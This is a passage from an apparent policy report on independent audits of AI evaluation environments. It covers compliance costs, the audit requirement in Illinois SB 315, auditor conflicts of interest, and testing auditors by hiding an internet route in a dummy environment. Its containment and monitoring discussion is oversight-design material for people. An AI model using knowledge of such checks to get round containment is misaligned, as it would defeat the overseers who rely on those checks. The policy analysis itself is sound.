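*Compliance Cautions* reports that one organisation had assigned 10 per cent of its workforce to compliance. It also reports that New York City Cyber Command, which oversees security for 143 city departments and agencies, had five employees and three consultants working only on compliance, and that each department had its own compliance team.

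In early 2018, three auditors spent parts of January and February checking one of the city's networks, which had about 150 users, against the federal tax standard. The compliance team and several technicians had spent about four months preparing. If all eight members of the team worked on this full time, the preparation took more than two and a half person-years, not counting the technicians' time.

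These are individual cases, not averages, and some of the preparation was probably repairs the city needed anyway. But other organisations prepare only when an audit is near and neglect security again afterwards, so they bear much of the cost and are protected for only part of the year.

Few independent AI evaluators could spare eight people for four months. The payment card industry handles a similar problem by requiring less of smaller firms. Merchants with fewer than a million transactions a year generally fill in a questionnaire and pass remote scans, while the largest also need an on-site audit. This keeps costs down for small merchants but leaves most merchants with the weaker check.

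An evaluator's size would be a poor guide to how extensive its audit should be, because a small evaluator may test the same unfiltered model as a large lab. A regulator could instead scale the audit to the danger of the tests. It could also accept a single audit of an environment that several developers share.

Audits under different laws can also overlap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice, so a developer may be able to keep one set of records for all three. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, but the largest developers have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors, and a containment rule could add another inspection. Developers would repeat less work if each authority accepted reports prepared for the others.

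### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the requirement as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

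According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance. Much of that compliance is with a framework the developer wrote itself. If the framework barely mentions containment, the auditor may have no reason to inspect an evaluation environment.

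The reference to accepted standards may also be difficult to apply because few exist for AI, although auditors have until 2028 to agree on some methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

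A yearly audit is also infrequent for systems that change so fast. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, along with automated monitoring and extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. For an evaluation environment, a yearly audit could cover who has the authority to stop a test, and a script could check the network before each run.

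### Finding independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to increase the number of AI auditors without lowering their quality. Several contributors to their report work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from audit requirements. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, also sees a need for outside evaluators, calling them "crucial".

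The people best able to audit a test environment are often those who run such environments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessors also provide developers with extra expertise and staff during busy testing periods. Without rules on conflicts of interest, a firm could help a developer with its tests and later audit them.

Payment is another problem. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators have described being careful because "we want them to let us back in." A ban on financial interests, like the one in Illinois, would presumably stop an auditor from owning shares in a developer, but it would not obviously help an auditor who needs the developer to hire it again next year.

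Some evaluators depend less on developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with AI companies would set the group back but not threaten its existence. An auditor still needs the company's permission to see confidential records unless the law provides access.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies and whether the state should define an adequate audit. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for their profession.

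Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, make them wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Liu's finding that breaches fell after the PCAOB inspected auditors gives this idea a little support.

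An AI regulator could test auditors as Rahaman and colleagues tested scanners, by hiding a route to the internet in a dummy environment and counting how many auditors find it. The payment card industry already uses a test site to approve scanning services. The approved services in the study still missed between 8 and 13 of the 29 detectable flaws, so the regulator would probably need to change the hidden faults often and repeat the test without warning.
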